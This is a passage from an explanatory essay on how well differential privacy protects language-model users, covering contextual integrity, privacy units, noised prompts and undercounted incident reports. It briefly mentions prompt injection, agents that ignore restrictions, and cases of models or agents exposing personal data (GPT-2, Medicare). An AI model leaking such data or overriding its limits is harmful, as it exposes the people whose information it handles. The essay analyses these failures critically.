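This criticism concerns how much differential privacy covers and gives no reason to doubt its guarantee. It does count against any company that answers every privacy question by quoting an ε. It also weakens the argument that privacy and AI safety are separate subjects, because prompt injection and agents that ignore restrictions are standard topics in safety research, and both can expose personal data.

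### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain why the same disclosure can be fine in one setting and wrong in another. It describes a flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Brown and colleagues give the example of Bob, who texts a crisis line during a mental health emergency. The counsellor may alert the emergency services if Bob is in danger, but otherwise must not pass on what he wrote.

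Differential privacy does not account for these features. It limits each record's effect in the same way, whoever is asking and whatever the record contains. This can give too much protection or too little. A plumber who advertises a phone number on a single web page wants strangers to find it, but a privately trained model will probably not learn it. A company credit card number may appear in hundreds of employees' emails and still be confidential, but the guarantee hardly protects it.

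Sometimes the violation happens before training begins. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, admitted that it had shared conversation data with a for-profit company that wanted to improve customer service software. People who had texted the helpline in distress would not have expected this, so by the standard of contextual integrity, sharing the data was already a violation, and training with a small ε could not undo it.

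### Why text has no natural privacy unit

Brown and colleagues' main objection concerns the privacy unit. Suppose Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody and later tells Charlie the news. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages from the training data, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Even removing every conversation Alice took part in would leave the news in Bob's conversation with Charlie.

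Even a guarantee that covers everything a user writes therefore protects this secret only through group privacy. If ε is 2 for each user and all three friends mention the divorce, the group's ε is 6, so an attacker who starts with even odds could become 99.8% sure of the divorce.

A secret may be about someone who wrote none of the text. In the Enron emails, an employee sends a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife to arrange insurance. If the number appears only in that employee's emails, a user-level guarantee for the employee also protects the wife. But nobody could promise her that protection without knowing whether the number also appears in anyone else's emails.

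Information can still be sensitive when many people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. A model trained on their emails could have learned what they were investigating. With ε = 2 for each journalist, ε for the group would be at least 600, which gives no protection.

Brown and colleagues say the ideal would be a "secret-level" guarantee, under which removing every trace of one secret would hardly change the model. A developer providing this guarantee would have to find every trace, including remarks that only a friend would understand. Differential privacy is attractive largely because it doesn't require that search.

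"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" (Brown et al., 2022) concludes that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be fully public. A user could then adapt the model to private text on their own device, for their own use. This would prevent many leaks, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell which text people intended for everyone. In the GPT-2 case, for example, the contact details were on a public page.

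### Adding noise to prompts

Some researchers try to extend differential privacy to prompts by randomly altering the text before it leaves the user's device. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single method of protecting prompts can suit every use of a chatbot. For example, if someone asks about a medicine and the software substitutes a similar one, the provider can still guess the illness, and the user may get advice about the wrong drug.

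The choice of privacy unit is also a problem here. Hiding a whole conversation takes so much noise that the answers become useless, but if only individual words are hidden, the rest of the text can still reveal the secret. How much the noise matters depends on the user. Ganesh and colleagues imagine one person who could tolerate it because they want a rough marathon training plan and will check the details, and another who could not because they need accurate summaries of confidential company reports.

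A review of 31 papers on protecting prompts found that over three-quarters proposed methods for general use and more than half did not discuss their limitations. None of the 11 available tools it examined used differential privacy, although the technique is common in the research. The review's argument does not cover the extraction of training data, so it is not evidence against DP-SGD.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

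Supporters of differential privacy can accept most of these criticisms and still recommend it. Brown and colleagues concede that training a model with differential privacy is better for an individual user than training the same model without it. They also say it works well when a secret is confined to one person's data, such as a search history or a record of a diagnosis. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' records risks exposing such secrets, even though chatbots can also leak information in many other ways.

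Memorised data can also be harder to contain than other leaks. A company can close an exposed database as soon as someone reports it, although it cannot recover any copies. But if a developer releases a downloadable model that has memorised a patient's record, every downloaded copy can keep revealing it. In that case, preventing memorisation during training is more useful than fixing it afterwards.

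Another reply is that when differentially private training stops a model from reciting a medical record, there is no incident to report. This is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by news reports, but it can't explain why there are few reports of leading chatbots reciting private records, because none of those chatbots appears to have a published differential privacy guarantee. It is more likely that filtering, deduplication and refusals prevented such leaks, or that nobody noticed them. The reply applies better to Google's keyboard, whose models learn from users' private typing and do have a guarantee.

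Ganesh and colleagues consider a similar defence of general tools for protecting prompts, that an imperfect tool is better than none. They answer that an imperfect tool may make people feel safe enough to share things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. They do not measure how often this happens, but their proposed remedy, stating a tool's limits clearly, takes little effort. A company that advertises private training could likewise tell users that the guarantee does not cover its stored copies of their chats.

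An agent that books a medical appointment needs the patient's real name and the exact date, and noise would make both useless. Differential privacy is better suited to an agent that needs only totals, or to a developer who wants to learn from many users' records of what their agents did. Weinbaum and Kamp's *The case for differential privacy in the age of agentic AI* calls it one of the strongest answers available to the privacy problems of AI agents, but the Supabase and Medicare cases suggest otherwise.

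### What incident reports leave out

Public reports probably undercount the kinds of failure that differentially private training prevents, because these are harder to notice than other leaks. Someone who gets a stranger's phone number from a chatbot may assume the chatbot made it up, and a successful membership inference attack can leave no sign that the victim would see. By contrast, security researchers look for open databases, and hundreds of thousands of conversations in search results are hard to miss.

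The Medicare case became public only because OpenAI reviewed what it described as billions of agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the message the next day.

Case reports also don't show how common a failure is. 370,000 Grok conversations were exposed, but the reports don't give the total number of conversations, so the share exposed could be large or tiny. Counting incidents also gives the GPT-2 leak, which involved one person's contact details, the same weight as the OmniGPT breach, which involved 34 million messages.

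Databases of AI incidents have the same limitation if they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. The share of their entries that involve privacy would reflect how often people report privacy failures, which may differ greatly from how often such failures occur.

*Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) reviews 45 studies and identifies 19 privacy risks. It calls human error the most significant, at 9.45%, followed by memorisation of training data at 8.82%, while prompt injection gets 1.05%. These percentages are shares of all the times the studies mentioned a risk, so they don't measure how often each risk causes a leak. All 45 studies mentioned human error, 42 mentioned memorisation and five mentioned prompt injection. Estimating how many leaks private training could prevent would require developers to report leaks by cause, along with the number of conversations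 and agent runs they had checked.
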